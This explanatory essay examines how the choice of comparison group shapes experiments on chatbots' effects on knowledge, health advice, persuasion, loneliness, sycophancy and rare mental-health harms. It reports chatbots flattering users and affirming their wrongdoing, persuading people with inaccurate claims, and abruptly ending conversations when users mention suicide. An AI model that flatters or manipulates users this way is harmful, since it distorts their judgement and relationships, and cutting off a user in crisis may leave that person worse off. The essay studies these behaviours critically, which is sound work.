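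Google now shows AI-written summaries above its ordinary links (*Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, 2026), and people who find their answer there may never open the source pages. *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) reports a field experiment on how these summaries change what people do. A trial whose control group "searches the web" may therefore be comparing one AI system with another. The participants whom Zhao and colleagues paid to avoid AI assistants could presumably still read such summaries.

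The evidence on forums is less clear. Several studies that Blank and colleagues cite found less activity on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, after ChatGPT came out. But *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT (2026)* finds no such drop in Reddit communities during the first six months, when few people had adopted ChatGPT. By 2024–25, the share of posts that looked machine-written had risen by 2 to 3 percentage points more in the communities it studied than in comparison communities. So the alternative a forum offers to chatbot users can change slightly even if the forum stays just as busy.

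A trial on individuals can't detect changes of this kind. It takes the chatbot away from a few people and leaves everyone else's in place, so the control group lives in a world that chatbots have already altered. In mixture B, 19% of people would have had a false belief before chatbots existed. Now suppose that chatbots draw readers away from good health websites, some of the websites close, and the rate of false belief after a search rises from 15% to 18%. The rate without the chatbot becomes:

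(0.8 × 18%) + (0.1 × 30%) + (0.1 × 40%) = 21.4%

A perfectly run trial would now find that the chatbot reduces false beliefs by 1.4 points, from 21.4% to 20%. But compared with a world without chatbots, false beliefs are 1 point higher among users and 2.4 points higher among non-users. The trial would therefore count part of the harm to non-users as a benefit of the chatbot. A trial can also understate the benefit of a good chatbot if people in the control group learn accurate facts from friends who use it.

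Statisticians call this interference, which means that one person's treatment affects another's outcome. It could also matter for loneliness. When one person gives up AI assistants for two weeks, her friends still use theirs. If a whole circle of friends stopped together, they might have more time for one another, and the effect on each could be larger than the one Zhao and colleagues measured.

The right comparison depends on the decision. Someone deciding whether to ask a chatbot tonight should compare it with the friends and websites she has now, and a trial on individuals provides that comparison. A government considering a ban needs to know what would happen if everyone stopped using chatbots, including whether websites that have closed would come back. Researchers could randomly choose whole schools or towns to go without chatbots and compare them with others that keep using them. This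 would measure changes among friends and classmates, but not changes to Google or a national forum, because those would affect both groups.

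## What experiments show about users' beliefs

Most experiments on chatbots and beliefs compare a chatbot with a single alternative, such as a Google search or an official fact sheet. Such a trial can provide one term in the formula for the activities that chatbots replace, but not the total. It measures what people believe afterwards, whereas the EBU's study of AI news answers measured only what the assistants wrote.

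Most of the trials on knowledge and health advice used models from 2023 and 2024 that companies have since replaced, so their results are partly outdated. As of mid-2026, Tappin knew of no similar experiments on public knowledge with more advanced models. The persuasion trials are more up to date.

### No information and web search

People learned about as much from ChatGPT as from Google in two experiments on US crime rates and vaccine safety. In *AI chatbots and political learning*, Taylor and Richey randomly assigned people in nationally representative surveys to use ChatGPT (versions 3.5 and 4, according to Tappin), Google Search or no outside help. The ChatGPT users learned more than the people with no help. They also had a somewhat better understanding of the material they had looked up than the Google users did, but otherwise the two groups hardly differed.

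Beating no help at all is a low bar, as the supplement example showed.

A larger British trial focused on comparing chatbots with search engines. In *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had 1,147 people rate their agreement with true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19 policy. Each person then researched two of the four topics with either a search engine or one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral) and rated the statements again.

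Researching a topic widened the gap between users' agreement with true statements and their agreement with false ones by 0.26 on the scale of the researchers' statistical model. It widened by 0.02 more with a chatbot than with a search engine (95% interval −0.09 to 0.13). Chatbot users finished in 18 minutes on average, compared with 20 for search engine users.

The researchers conclude that chatbots and search increase knowledge to the same extent, but the data don't quite support this. They had decided in advance to treat any difference between −0.05 and 0.05 as negligible, and they point out that their interval contains this whole range. But an interval shows equivalence only if it fits inside the negligible range, and theirs is more than twice as wide. A shortfall of 0.09 would be about a third of the average benefit of doing the research. The trial is good evidence that these chatbots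 weren't drastically worse than search, but it can't rule out a moderate difference in either direction. The AI Security Institute, where several of the researchers work, is therefore too confident when it says in its Frontier AI Trends Report that the gains were almost exactly the same.

In another experiment, with 1,711 people, Luettgau and colleagues instructed GPT-4o either to be persuasive or to support whatever the user already believed. Neither instruction made a detectable difference to how well people told true statements from false ones (0.03, with an interval from −0.06 to 0.12). The persuasive version could still have misled some people, because it argued for a randomly chosen side, and shifts towards the truth and away from it could have cancelled out. A chatbot that agrees with its users could also show no overall effect if it strengthens correct and incorrect beliefs alike.

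*Chatbot-guided Search delivers Low-Relevance News and can exacerbate Gender Gaps* reports a less favourable result from an experiment in which 922 people in the US and India were randomly assigned different ways of finding news. People who used GPT-4o reported learning more than those who used Google News, but they were worse at recognising misinformation, particularly when they used it as a chatbot. This may be partly because GPT-4o found articles that were less relevant and more controversial. Researchers who asked people only how much they had learned would have reached the wrong conclusion.

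Chatbots and search engines have both changed since Luettgau and colleagues compared them. The trial used chatbots from a generation that mostly couldn't search the web, and search engines now show AI-written summaries.

### Expert text

Chatbots do less well when compared with material written by experts. Tappin describes a 2026 review of experiments that compared chatbots, mostly versions of ChatGPT, with scientific information from organisations such as the World Health Organization and the US Department of Energy. The chatbot left people with beliefs about science that were at least as accurate as those produced by the organisations' information in some experiments, and less accurate in others.

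The clearest case of a chatbot doing worse than experts is an experiment on political headlines. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023) showed 2,159 Americans 40 real headlines, half of them true. Some participants saw only the headlines, some also saw fact-checks by people, some also saw fact-checks by ChatGPT 3.5, and some could choose whether to see ChatGPT's fact-checks. The main outcome was discernment, the percentage of true headlines a participant believed minus the percentage of false headlines they believed.

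Human fact-checks raised discernment by 18 points. ChatGPT's lowered it by 4.5 points among people who had to see them, a difference small enough to be chance. Yet ChatGPT had correctly labelled 18 of the 20 false headlines. Its weakness was with the true ones:

| ChatGPT's verdict | True headlines | False headlines |
|---|---|---|
| True | 3 | 0 |
| Unsure | 13 | 2 |
| False | 4 | 18 |

Nearly all the benefit of the human fact-checks came from confirming true headlines, which raised belief in them by 16 points. The fact-checks hardly changed belief in the false headlines. ChatGPT confirmed only three true headlines, so it had little chance of producing the same benefit.

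Its mistakes also misled people. Belief in the four true headlines that it called false fell by 12.8 points, and belief in the two false headlines that it was unsure about rose by 9.1. Because these were a fifth of the true headlines and a tenth of the false ones, their combined effect on discernment was:

(0.2 × −12.8) − (0.1 × 9.1) ≈ −3.5 points

That accounts for most of the 4.5-point drop. ChatGPT's answers were often uncertain because it had no information about whether the event had happened. A current chatbot that can look up the news should confirm many more true headlines, so the result may well not hold today, but someone would have to repeat the experiment to find out.

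DeVerna and colleagues also labeled the two kinds of fact-check differently. They told people when a fact-check came from ChatGPT but described the human ones only as fact-checking information, so some of the gap could reflect distrust of ChatGPT rather than the quality of what it wrote. Human fact-checkers also can't cover everything that circulates online. For a headline that nobody has checked, the realistic alternative to ChatGPT's verdict is the headline alone, and compared with that, ChatGPT made no detectable difference overall.

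*Critically examining the potential for Generative AI conversations to reduce vaccine skepticism* compares ChatGPT with a fact sheet about COVID vaccines. ChatGPT reduced confidence in sceptical beliefs by 6.4% and intentions to refuse the vaccine by 4.3%, while the fact sheet's effects were below 1.9%. But both reduced agreement with misinformation by more than 6%, and the effect on intentions had weakened a month later. Scimex's *Can ChatGPT turn a climate change sceptic around?* summarises Australian research on climate sceptics, which also found that ChatGPT's effects were small, inconsistent and prone to fade.

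Part of a chatbot's advantage over a document may be that people can ask it for what they need. Ash, Galletta and Opocher built BallotBot, a chatbot with access to California's official voter guide, and randomly gave voters either BallotBot or an ordinary digital guide around the November 2024 election. BallotBot users were better at answering in-depth questions about the ballot measures, and less overconfident. They could use the chatbot while they answered, so their better answers show that they found information more easily, not that they remembered more.

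As with the pharmacist in the supplement case, a comparison with expert text is not very informative about people who would never have read the text. It is more useful to a health service deciding whether to publish a leaflet or launch a chatbot.

### An unrelated conversation

Experiments on changing people's minds often have the control group talk to a chatbot about something neutral. This helps isolate the effect of the chatbot's arguments, but, like the word games in the Replika trial, it isn't what people would otherwise have been doing.

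Costello, Pennycook and Rand used this kind of comparator in their well-known work, in which a chatbot persuaded believers in conspiracy theories to doubt them. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) note in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that later research found chatbots can also persuade people to adopt conspiracy beliefs. The effect of chatbots on conspiracy beliefs therefore depends heavily on which side they argue, so a single figure for it would be meaningless.

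People's opinion of a chatbot also affects how much it persuades them. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans discuss with ChatGPT an economic misconception they held. Some first read a short message saying that the chatbot was biased against their political party, and this reduced its persuasive effect by 28%. Simply telling people that AI wrote a message seems to have less effect. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which this disclosure didn't make the message less persuasive.

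### Health advice

The Oxford trial of medical advice has a more realistic comparator than most. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK written scenarios, such as a bad headache, and asked them to imagine having the symptoms at home. Participants chose one of five levels of care, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions they thought relevant. The researchers randomly assigned them to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group that could use any method they normally would. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, usually the National Health Service's.

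The chatbot users were worse than the control group at naming relevant conditions. Fewer than 34.5% of their answers included one, and the odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high in the control group. If a third of the chatbot users' answers included one, that ratio implies about 47% for the control group. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing the right level of care, which probably matters more for a patient's health. Only 43% of answers about the level of care were right overall, and people in every group tended to underestimate how serious the symptoms were.

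The models did far better when Bean and colleagues gave them the scenarios directly, naming a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and choosing the right level of care 56.3% of the time. The researchers searched the conversations to find out what caused the gap.

| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the full scenario | Mentioned one when talking to a participant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
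| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

Much of the loss happened because people didn't tell the chatbot enough. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message left out important information, and in 9 of those 16 the user never supplied it. The chatbots also responded inconsistently. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

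The rest of the loss came between the conversation and the final answer. A relevant condition came up in at least 65% of conversations with each model but in barely a third of final answers. The chatbots suggested 2.2 conditions per conversation on average, and only 34% of these were correct. People then listed 1.3 conditions on average, of which 39% were correct, so they were barely better than chance at picking out the correct suggestions.

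A model's score when tested alone is a poor guide to its effect on users. Models sometimes scored above 80% on exam questions about the same conditions for which the people using them scored below 20%. Tests with simulated patients were also a poor guide. When Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with language models, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and they did poorly on different scenarios than real people did.

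The trial took place between August and October 2024. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical tests, but say it is unclear whether people using them would do better. A newer model that asked about missing symptoms would address one of the main causes of failure. The use of scenarios also limits how well the results apply to real patients, who know more about their own symptoms than they could learn from a paragraph, but may be frightened or in pain.

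### Persuasion

For persuasion, the relevant alternative is whatever else a campaign or charity would have sent. Tappin, who has worked on several of these studies, reports that recent chatbots have consistently large effects compared with no message at all. They have a smaller advantage over static text such as an email, and the evidence is mixed on whether they beat a video advertisement. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes a trial of more than 2,000 people in which about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her.

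*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) is the largest study of how chatbots persuade. It covers nearly 77,000 people in the UK and 91,000 conversations, according to the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025). The researchers randomly varied the model, the strategy and whether people had a conversation or read a single message written by a model. The most effective strategy was to give people a lot of information. Hackenburg and colleagues instructed their chatbots to use this strategy when testing them against skilled people.

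Four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026 involved 6,923 people and used models that included GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20. In three of them, each participant discussed a UK policy by text for about 14 minutes with either a chatbot or a person, without being told which. The table shows how far each kind of human persuader moved people's agreement on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with an unrelated chat, and how much further the chatbots moved it.

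| Human persuaders | Human effect (points) | Chatbots' lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had chosen the issues, spent about eight hours preparing and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the coaching, 43 of them practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at each point in their own conversations. They improved by about 1 point, which could have been due to chance.

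The chatbots were more persuasive than the debaters mainly because they wrote more. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the chatbots write short replies at the debaters' speed, the chatbots' lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across all the groups, human and chatbot, those who made more claims were more persuasive.

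Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and participants' suspicions that their partner had made things up were almost unrelated to how inaccurate the partner's claims were. Some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were much less accurate. The shift in agreement therefore can't show whether anyone was harmed, because a policy opinion isn't true or false in the way that a claim about a supplement is. To judge harm, researchers would have to compare the false claims people came to believe with those they would have picked up from the leaflets, advertisements and arguments that the chatbot replaced.

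The fourth experiment measured real donations. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with an unrelated chat, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6p and Claude raised it by 21.3p.

These experiments compare chatbots with human persuaders, but the conditions suited the chatbots because all communication was by text and between strangers. Participants couldn't paste in prepared answers, which may have slowed the human persuaders. Canvassers normally talk to people face to face, and people may trust a message from a friend more than one from a stranger. The results are strong evidence that current chatbots beat skilled people at typed persuasion, but they don't show that a campaign would win more votes by replacing its canvassers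 with chatbots.

Tappin points out that reaching people is often harder than persuading them. Suppose 1% of voters would spend 14 minutes arguing with a campaign's chatbot and move by 13 points, while half of all voters would watch a short video that moves viewers by half a point. Averaged across all voters, the chatbot's effect is 0.13 points and the video's is 0.25. The video has nearly twice the overall effect, even though the chatbot moves each user 26 times as much as the video moves each viewer.

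Most of the effect also wore off. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, typically about ten months after the policy conversations. Among those who replied, the chatbots' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was not distinguishable from zero. Four and a half months after the fundraising experiment, the persuasion had no detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

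### Long use and users' own questions

Nearly all these trials measure the effect of a single short session. Sehgal (2025), for example, tested three-minute conversations about the HPV vaccine with 930 hesitant parents. Following people up months later shows how long the effect of one conversation lasts, but not the effect of talking to a chatbot every day. If each conversation has a lasting effect of 1.9 points, ten might add up to 19, or the later ones might add nothing because the user has already heard the arguments. A regular user might also learn when to distrust the chatbot, or might stop checking its claims against other sources.

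Researchers also chose nearly all the topics, and they chose ones with known answers so that they could score the results. People's own questions are often more obscure, and a chatbot is more likely to be wrong about a little-known supplement than about a well-documented subject like climate change. People may also care more about the answers to their own questions, or word those questions in a way that invites the reply they want.

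The headline experiment gives a hint of how much it matters whether people choose to see ChatGPT's verdict. Among people who had that choice, those who looked were 29 points more likely to believe false headlines that ChatGPT had correctly called false. ChatGPT probably didn't cause this, because people who had to see the same verdicts showed no such increase. Those who chose to look may have done so for headlines they already found plausible.

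*More than Decision Support* (2026) describes how 25 patients in China used chatbots for their own health concerns between visits to the doctor over four weeks. A study this small can show how people use chatbots over time, but not whether their beliefs end up more accurate than they would have been without them. A trial large enough to find out would need doctors to work out the right answer to each participant's question without knowing whether the participant had used a chatbot.

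## What experiments show about distress, loneliness and conflict

Researchers can check a belief about a supplement against the medical evidence, but they usually can't determine who was right in a family quarrel. The conclusions of experiments on quarrels, loneliness and distress therefore depend heavily on the comparison group. Several of the best-known experiments compare one chatbot with another, so they can't show whether people would have been better off using neither.

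### Chatbots that take the user's side

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. In the *Science* study that Tappin criticises, the 11 models tested affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*).

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain in a preprint of the study that the human answers to 3,027 requests for advice came from top-voted Reddit replies and professional advice columnists. The researchers also used 2,000 Reddit posts in which people described a quarrel and asked whether they were in the wrong. They chose only posts where the community had decided that the poster was.

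The 49% is roughly the average of three results: 48% for the requests for advice, 51% for the quarrels, and 47% for statements about harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature. These are probably differences in percentage points rather than proportional increases, because the human rate for the quarrels was zero and no rate can be proportionally 51% higher than zero. On the requests for advice, humans affirmed the action 39% of the time, so the models' rate would be about 87%. If the increase were proportional, it would be about 58%.

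That zero describes the community's verdict, which can differ from one person's judgment. If 80% of commenters think a poster was wrong, the verdict goes against her, but a commenter picked at random would have a 20% chance of taking her side. There is no human rate to compare with the 47% for harmful acts.

The rates for advice and harmful acts also count only replies that clearly approved or disapproved. A typical model gave such a reply to 885 of the 3,027 requests for advice. Cheng and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared the models with paid online workers, and the preprint reports it for other ways of counting the replies. This is good evidence that these models, which date from 2025 or earlier, sided with users more than strangers do, though the size of the gap is less certain.

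### What an affirming chatbot changed

To test how sycophancy affects people, Cheng and colleagues asked 800 Americans to recall a real quarrel and discuss it with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers instructed the chatbot to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" in one group and as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable" in the other.

Afterwards, people rated how right they had been on a scale from 1 to 7. The group with the affirming chatbot scored about 1 point (25%) higher. Their willingness to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship was about half a point (10%) lower. The effects were larger in two other experiments, in which 1,605 people imagined themselves in a quarrel and read a single reply.

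The percentages imply average ratings of roughly 5.2 with the affirming chatbot and 4.2 with the condemning one. But they don't show which chatbot moved people. That depends on how the same people would have rated themselves without either:

| Rating without either chatbot | Effect of the affirming chatbot | Effect of the condemning chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| 4.2 | +1.0 | 0 |
| 4.7 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
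| 5.2 | 0 | −1.0 |
| 5.5 | −0.3 | −1.3 |

The last row might describe people who would otherwise have talked to a very loyal friend. Compared with that friend, even the affirming chatbot would have mildly corrected their view.

Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments had no neutral chatbot, and explain that people often took neutral replies as approval. The affirming chatbot was realistic, since it approved of users' actions about as often as commercial chatbots did. But it was compared with a chatbot that condemned everyone who described a quarrel, and no company is likely to release one like that.

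It is also unclear whether feeling more in the right was a harm. In the imagined quarrels, Reddit users had judged that the person was wrong, so a reply that made people feel right probably misled them. In the real quarrels, nobody established who was at fault. The condemning chatbot would have told someone she was wrong even if the other person had treated her badly, and she might have apologised when she shouldn't have.

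The experiment shows that a chatbot's attitude can change how people judge their own behaviour after a single conversation. That is a good reason for a company to care how often its chatbot takes the user's side. But the experiment doesn't show that people who discuss their quarrels with a chatbot end up less willing to apologise than they would otherwise have been.

### Would a friend have flattered them too?

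*Science* published an exchange about the human baseline in July 2026. *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (Simanaitis, 2026) quotes a letter from Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University, who argued that highly rated comments and expert answers may not reflect real social life, and that people are likely to be sycophantic too.

Cheng and colleagues largely accepted the point. In their reply, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, they write that any single human baseline is imperfect because people use chatbots in several roles, including adviser, editor and neutral outsider. They had compared chatbots with people who had no stake in the quarrel because many users expect a chatbot to be neutral. They call it "an open question" whether people close to the user would differ more or less from a chatbot.

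Friends might differ in either direction, because they may want to please but may also know the other person in the quarrel and have to live with the consequences of bad advice.

In one of the experiments with imagined quarrels, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that the reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI, although a chatbot had written all the replies. People trusted the supposed human more, but the flattery affected their judgement about equally in both groups. This is some indirect evidence that a friend who flatters as much as a chatbot could do as much damage.

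However, flattery had a stronger effect on participants who thought the adviser was objective. Most people know that a friend is on their side and may allow for it, but they may not do the same with a chatbot. If so, a chatbot could mislead people more than a friend even if both took their side equally often. This evidence is weaker, because the researchers didn't randomly assign people to see the adviser as objective. People who are easily persuaded may also be quicker to call an adviser objective.

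### A neutral chatbot and three weeks of use

Some of the same researchers later added the neutral chatbot, in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026). In five studies, they compared a sycophantic version of GPT-4o with one that presented several perspectives without taking sides. They used a second model to remove any leftover praise from the neutral version's replies.

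In an additional experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation with the sycophantic chatbot didn't make them blame the other person in a conflict more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with the neutral chatbot did. This doesn't contradict the *Science* study, which asked people about their own conduct, but it is a reason to suspect that some of the difference in that study came from the chatbot that condemned people.

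The longest of the five studies lasted three weeks and had 1,364 participants. Those who used a chatbot had 12 conversations with it about personal matters. The researchers chose topics where the user had done or was considering something unwise, such as neglecting sleep or refusing to help someone, because flattery is most likely to matter in such cases.

People who had used the sycophantic chatbot were less satisfied with their real social lives than the neutral group, scoring 5.51 versus 5.70 on a 7-point scale. If satisfaction follows a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from the neutral group would be more satisfied than one who had used the sycophantic chatbot about 56% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. Those who had used the sycophantic chatbot spent as much time with other people as the neutral group did.

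Ibrahim and colleagues think the chatbot raised the standard by which participants judged their friends. In the neutral group, participants felt better understood by the people in their lives than by the chatbot, by 0.56 points. In the sycophantic group, the gap was only 0.13. When the researchers adjusted for this gap, the difference in satisfaction was no longer statistically significant. That fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, because they randomised the chatbot's style and not how well understood participants felt.

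People felt better just after talking to the sycophantic chatbot than after talking to the neutral one, but the two chatbots didn't differ in their effect on emotional well-being over the study. The effect on social satisfaction is less certain than a main result because the researchers had preregistered it as exploratory.

The study included a group that used no AI, which could have provided something close to the no-use baseline. But that group completed surveys only at the start and end, while the researchers measured social satisfaction every week in the other groups. The main findings compare chatbots only with each other. They show that a neutral chatbot might be better for users' social lives than a flattering one, but they don't show that either is worse than using no chatbot.

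It may also be hard to get people to use a neutral chatbot. When 500 people tried unlabelled sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots, 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the other participants to say it gave the most useful advice.

### Therabot and its waiting list

Experts trained a chatbot called Therabot to treat distress, and researchers tested it on people with symptoms of depression, anxiety or an eating disorder. After four weeks, Therabot users' symptoms had improved significantly more than those of a control group. As Tappin explains, the control group received no treatment, but the researchers told them they were on a waiting list for Therabot.

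Research suggests that being on a waiting list can make symptoms worse, so it isn't the same as being left alone. Tappin attributes this to the stress of knowing that you could be getting treatment but aren't. People might also put off looking for other help because they expect treatment soon.

This could affect the result. In an invented example, people's scores on a symptom scale fall by 8 points over four weeks with Therabot.

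| Alternative to Therabot | Fall in symptoms with the alternative | Therabot's apparent benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting list | 1 point | 7 points |
| No treatment and no waiting list | 3 points | 5 points |
| A self-help app | 5 points | 3 points |
| A human therapist | 8 points | 0 points |

A trial with a waiting list would report a benefit of 7 points, of which 2 came from the harm of waiting.

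The university's press release and later media coverage nevertheless suggested that Therabot rivalled human therapy. The trial can't establish that, because its control group had no therapist. One could compare the improvement in Therabot's users with that in earlier trials of human therapy, but the patients in those trials may have been more or less ill, and some would have recovered anyway.

A waiting list is still the right comparison for some people. Human therapists are scarce, and a patient who would otherwise wait six months for one would experience the stress of waiting. For her, the full 7 points might be a fair estimate. It would be too high for someone who would otherwise start seeing a therapist next week, and perhaps for someone who had never thought of seeking treatment.

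### Loneliness compared with what?

Experiments on loneliness published in the *Journal of Consumer Research* compared a chatbot with several alternatives, so they are unusually informative about the choice of baseline. Tappin describes three of them. In one, people spent 15 minutes talking to GPT-3, talking to an anonymous stranger online, watching YouTube or sitting with their thoughts. The other two used GPT-4.

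| What the comparison group did | Loneliness with the chatbot |
|---|---|
| Talked to an anonymous stranger | Fell by roughly the same amount |
| Watched YouTube | Fell, but didn't fall with YouTube |
| Sat with their thoughts | Fell, but didn't fall with sitting alone |
| Wrote in a journal | Fell relative to journaling |
| Had no assigned conversation for a week | Lower on most days, but not all |

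None of the groups spent the time with friends or family, which may be the most important comparison. Tappin points out that if a stranger on the internet relieves loneliness as well as a chatbot does, someone close might do so better. He also thinks some of the study's design and analysis choices were poor, which is a reason for some caution about the exact results.

Even without a trial that includes friends, we can work out how often a chatbot would have to replace them to do harm. Suppose that a chatbot lowers loneliness by 6 points, a friend lowers it by 10 and YouTube doesn't change it. If a share f of users would otherwise have called a friend and the rest would have watched YouTube, the two sides balance when:

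10f + 0(1 − f) = 6, so f = 0.6

The chatbot would reduce average loneliness unless more than 60% of users would otherwise have called a friend. Even if the average fell, each of those users would be 4 points lonelier than if they had called.

In the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, people who gave up AI assistants for two weeks became slightly less lonely. That result and the results of these experiments could both be right, despite the apparent conflict. Someone alone on a particular evening may feel better after a chat than after a video, while two weeks without chatbots may lead her to arrange more evenings with other people. A 15-minute experiment is too short for people to make other plans, so it can't detect that change.

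The four-week trial by OpenAI and MIT doesn't help with this comparison, because every group used ChatGPT. It also can't show whether heavy use makes people lonelier, because the researchers assigned people a configuration of the chatbot rather than an amount of use.

### Advice that people follow

In the British trial of personal advice, participants talked with GPT-4o for 20 minutes about health, careers or relationships. When Luettgau and colleagues contacted them two to three weeks later, 75.6% said they had followed its advice. Among those with the most severe problems, 62% said they had.

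The conversation brought no lasting gain in well-being compared with the control group, and temporarily reduced it. The control group also talked to a chatbot, about their hobbies and interests. This comparison separates the effect of discussing a problem from the effect of a pleasant chat, as the researchers intended. It can't show whether the advice left people better off than no conversation would have, because the trial would have found no difference if both kinds of chat had raised well-being equally.

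In the control group, where people had only discussed hobbies, 59.5% also said they had followed the chatbot's advice. Hobby suggestions are presumably easier to follow than career advice, but the figure shows that people will often report following whatever a chatbot suggests. The trial didn't measure how often people follow a friend's advice, so 75.6% could be high or low by comparison.

Some versions of the chatbot had access to personal details participants had provided. People who used these versions followed the advice slightly more often (77.7% compared with 73.6%) and reported higher well-being than people who got unpersonalised advice.

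The trial provides little evidence about dangerous advice, because the researchers blocked it. A separate model checked every reply and replaced any it flagged as potentially harmful. The researchers later reviewed the flagged replies by hand and found that, without the filter, 22 of the 2,302 participants (about 1%) would have received at least one potentially harmful reply. Blocking these replies was the ethical choice, but it means the finding about well-being applies to a chatbot with an extra safeguard.

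### Harms too rare for a trial

Suicide and psychosis are the outcomes that worry people most, but they are too rare for trials of this size to measure. Suppose that 1 in 100,000 people would have a psychotic episode during a certain period without a chatbot, and that using one doubles the risk. Researchers would like an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. For rare outcomes, the number of people they need in each group is approximately:

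n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p1 + p0) ÷ (p1 − p0)²

As before, p1 is the rate with the chatbot and p0 the rate without it. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. With 2 in 100,000 for p1 and 1 in 100,000 for p0:

n = 7.84 × 0.00003 ÷ 0.00001² ≈ 2.35 million

The trial would need about 4.7 million people, half of whom would have to avoid chatbots throughout. Even then, the researchers would expect only about 47 episodes in one group and 24 in the other.

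If a chatbot raised the risk by 10% instead of doubling it, an experiment would need about 165 million people in each group to detect the increase. Among 1.2 billion users, that increase would mean 1,200 additional episodes.

Researchers could reduce the number of participants needed by recruiting people at higher risk. If the rate without a chatbot were 1 in 100 and the chatbot doubled it, about 2,350 people in each group would be enough. But an ethics board would be unlikely to let researchers assign people with a history of psychosis to a chatbot that might cause a relapse. It might be more willing to let researchers help existing users stop using one. The results would also apply only to people at high risk, while much of the public concern is about users with no known history of mental illness.

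A company with hundreds of millions of users could run the larger trial by giving a new version of its chatbot to a random few million of them a month before everyone else. This would compare the new version with the old one, not with having no chatbot, and a month might be too short for the harm to develop. The bigger obstacle is that the company doesn't know which users later go to hospital.

### Why worrying language is not the same as harm

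Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues argue in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (2026) that counting alarming conversations in companies' transcripts is not an adequate substitute for counting alarming outcomes. Several of them are psychiatrists, and they point out that two people can write much the same thing in very different states of mind. The patients at highest risk sometimes say the least, and patients whose thoughts seem to have lost touch with reality may be no danger to anyone.

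Counting alarming transcripts can therefore include many people who are not harmed and miss many who are. Suppose that a detector flags 1,000 conversations, and 10 of the users later come to serious harm. Another 15 users come to harm after conversations that looked ordinary. Counting the flagged conversations would overstate the number of people harmed by a factor of 40 (1,000 compared with 25) and miss 15 of the 25. The count also doesn't show how many of the 25 would have come to harm without the chatbot.

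Harm can also build up even when no single reply is unsafe. Morrin and colleagues mention compulsive use, lost sleep and withdrawal from other people. A chatbot that is always kind and sensible could contribute to a breakdown if someone stays up every night talking to it.

Morrin and colleagues also warn that a cautious-looking reply isn't necessarily safe. Many chatbots end the conversation abruptly when a user mentions suicide. Research on psychotherapy links ending treatment too early with worse results, and studies of crisis lines find that people often improve while they stay in contact. Morrin and colleagues don't claim this proves that refusals are harmful, since a chatbot isn't a therapist. But a company that counts refusals as successes could be making some users worse off without knowing it.

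Conversation length also matters. Many tests of chatbots use about five exchanges, while the spirals that worry clinicians can run to hundreds of exchanges over days or weeks. OpenAI's own tests of up to 40 exchanges found that an August 2025 version of GPT-5 gave fewer desirable replies as conversations grew longer, although an October version held up better. The experiments on quarrels and advice used a single conversation. Ibrahim and colleagues ran 12 conversations per person, but their chatbot had no memory of earlier ones. These experiments' findings of little or no harm are therefore weak evidence about the heaviest users.

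### What health records could add

Psychiatric records cover far more people than a trial can. The simplest way to use them is to search doctors' notes for mentions of chatbots. Suppose a hospital searches the notes of 20,000 patients and finds 10 whose delusions seem to have grown worse while they were using a chatbot. That would show that doctors see such cases, and the notes might suggest how they develop.

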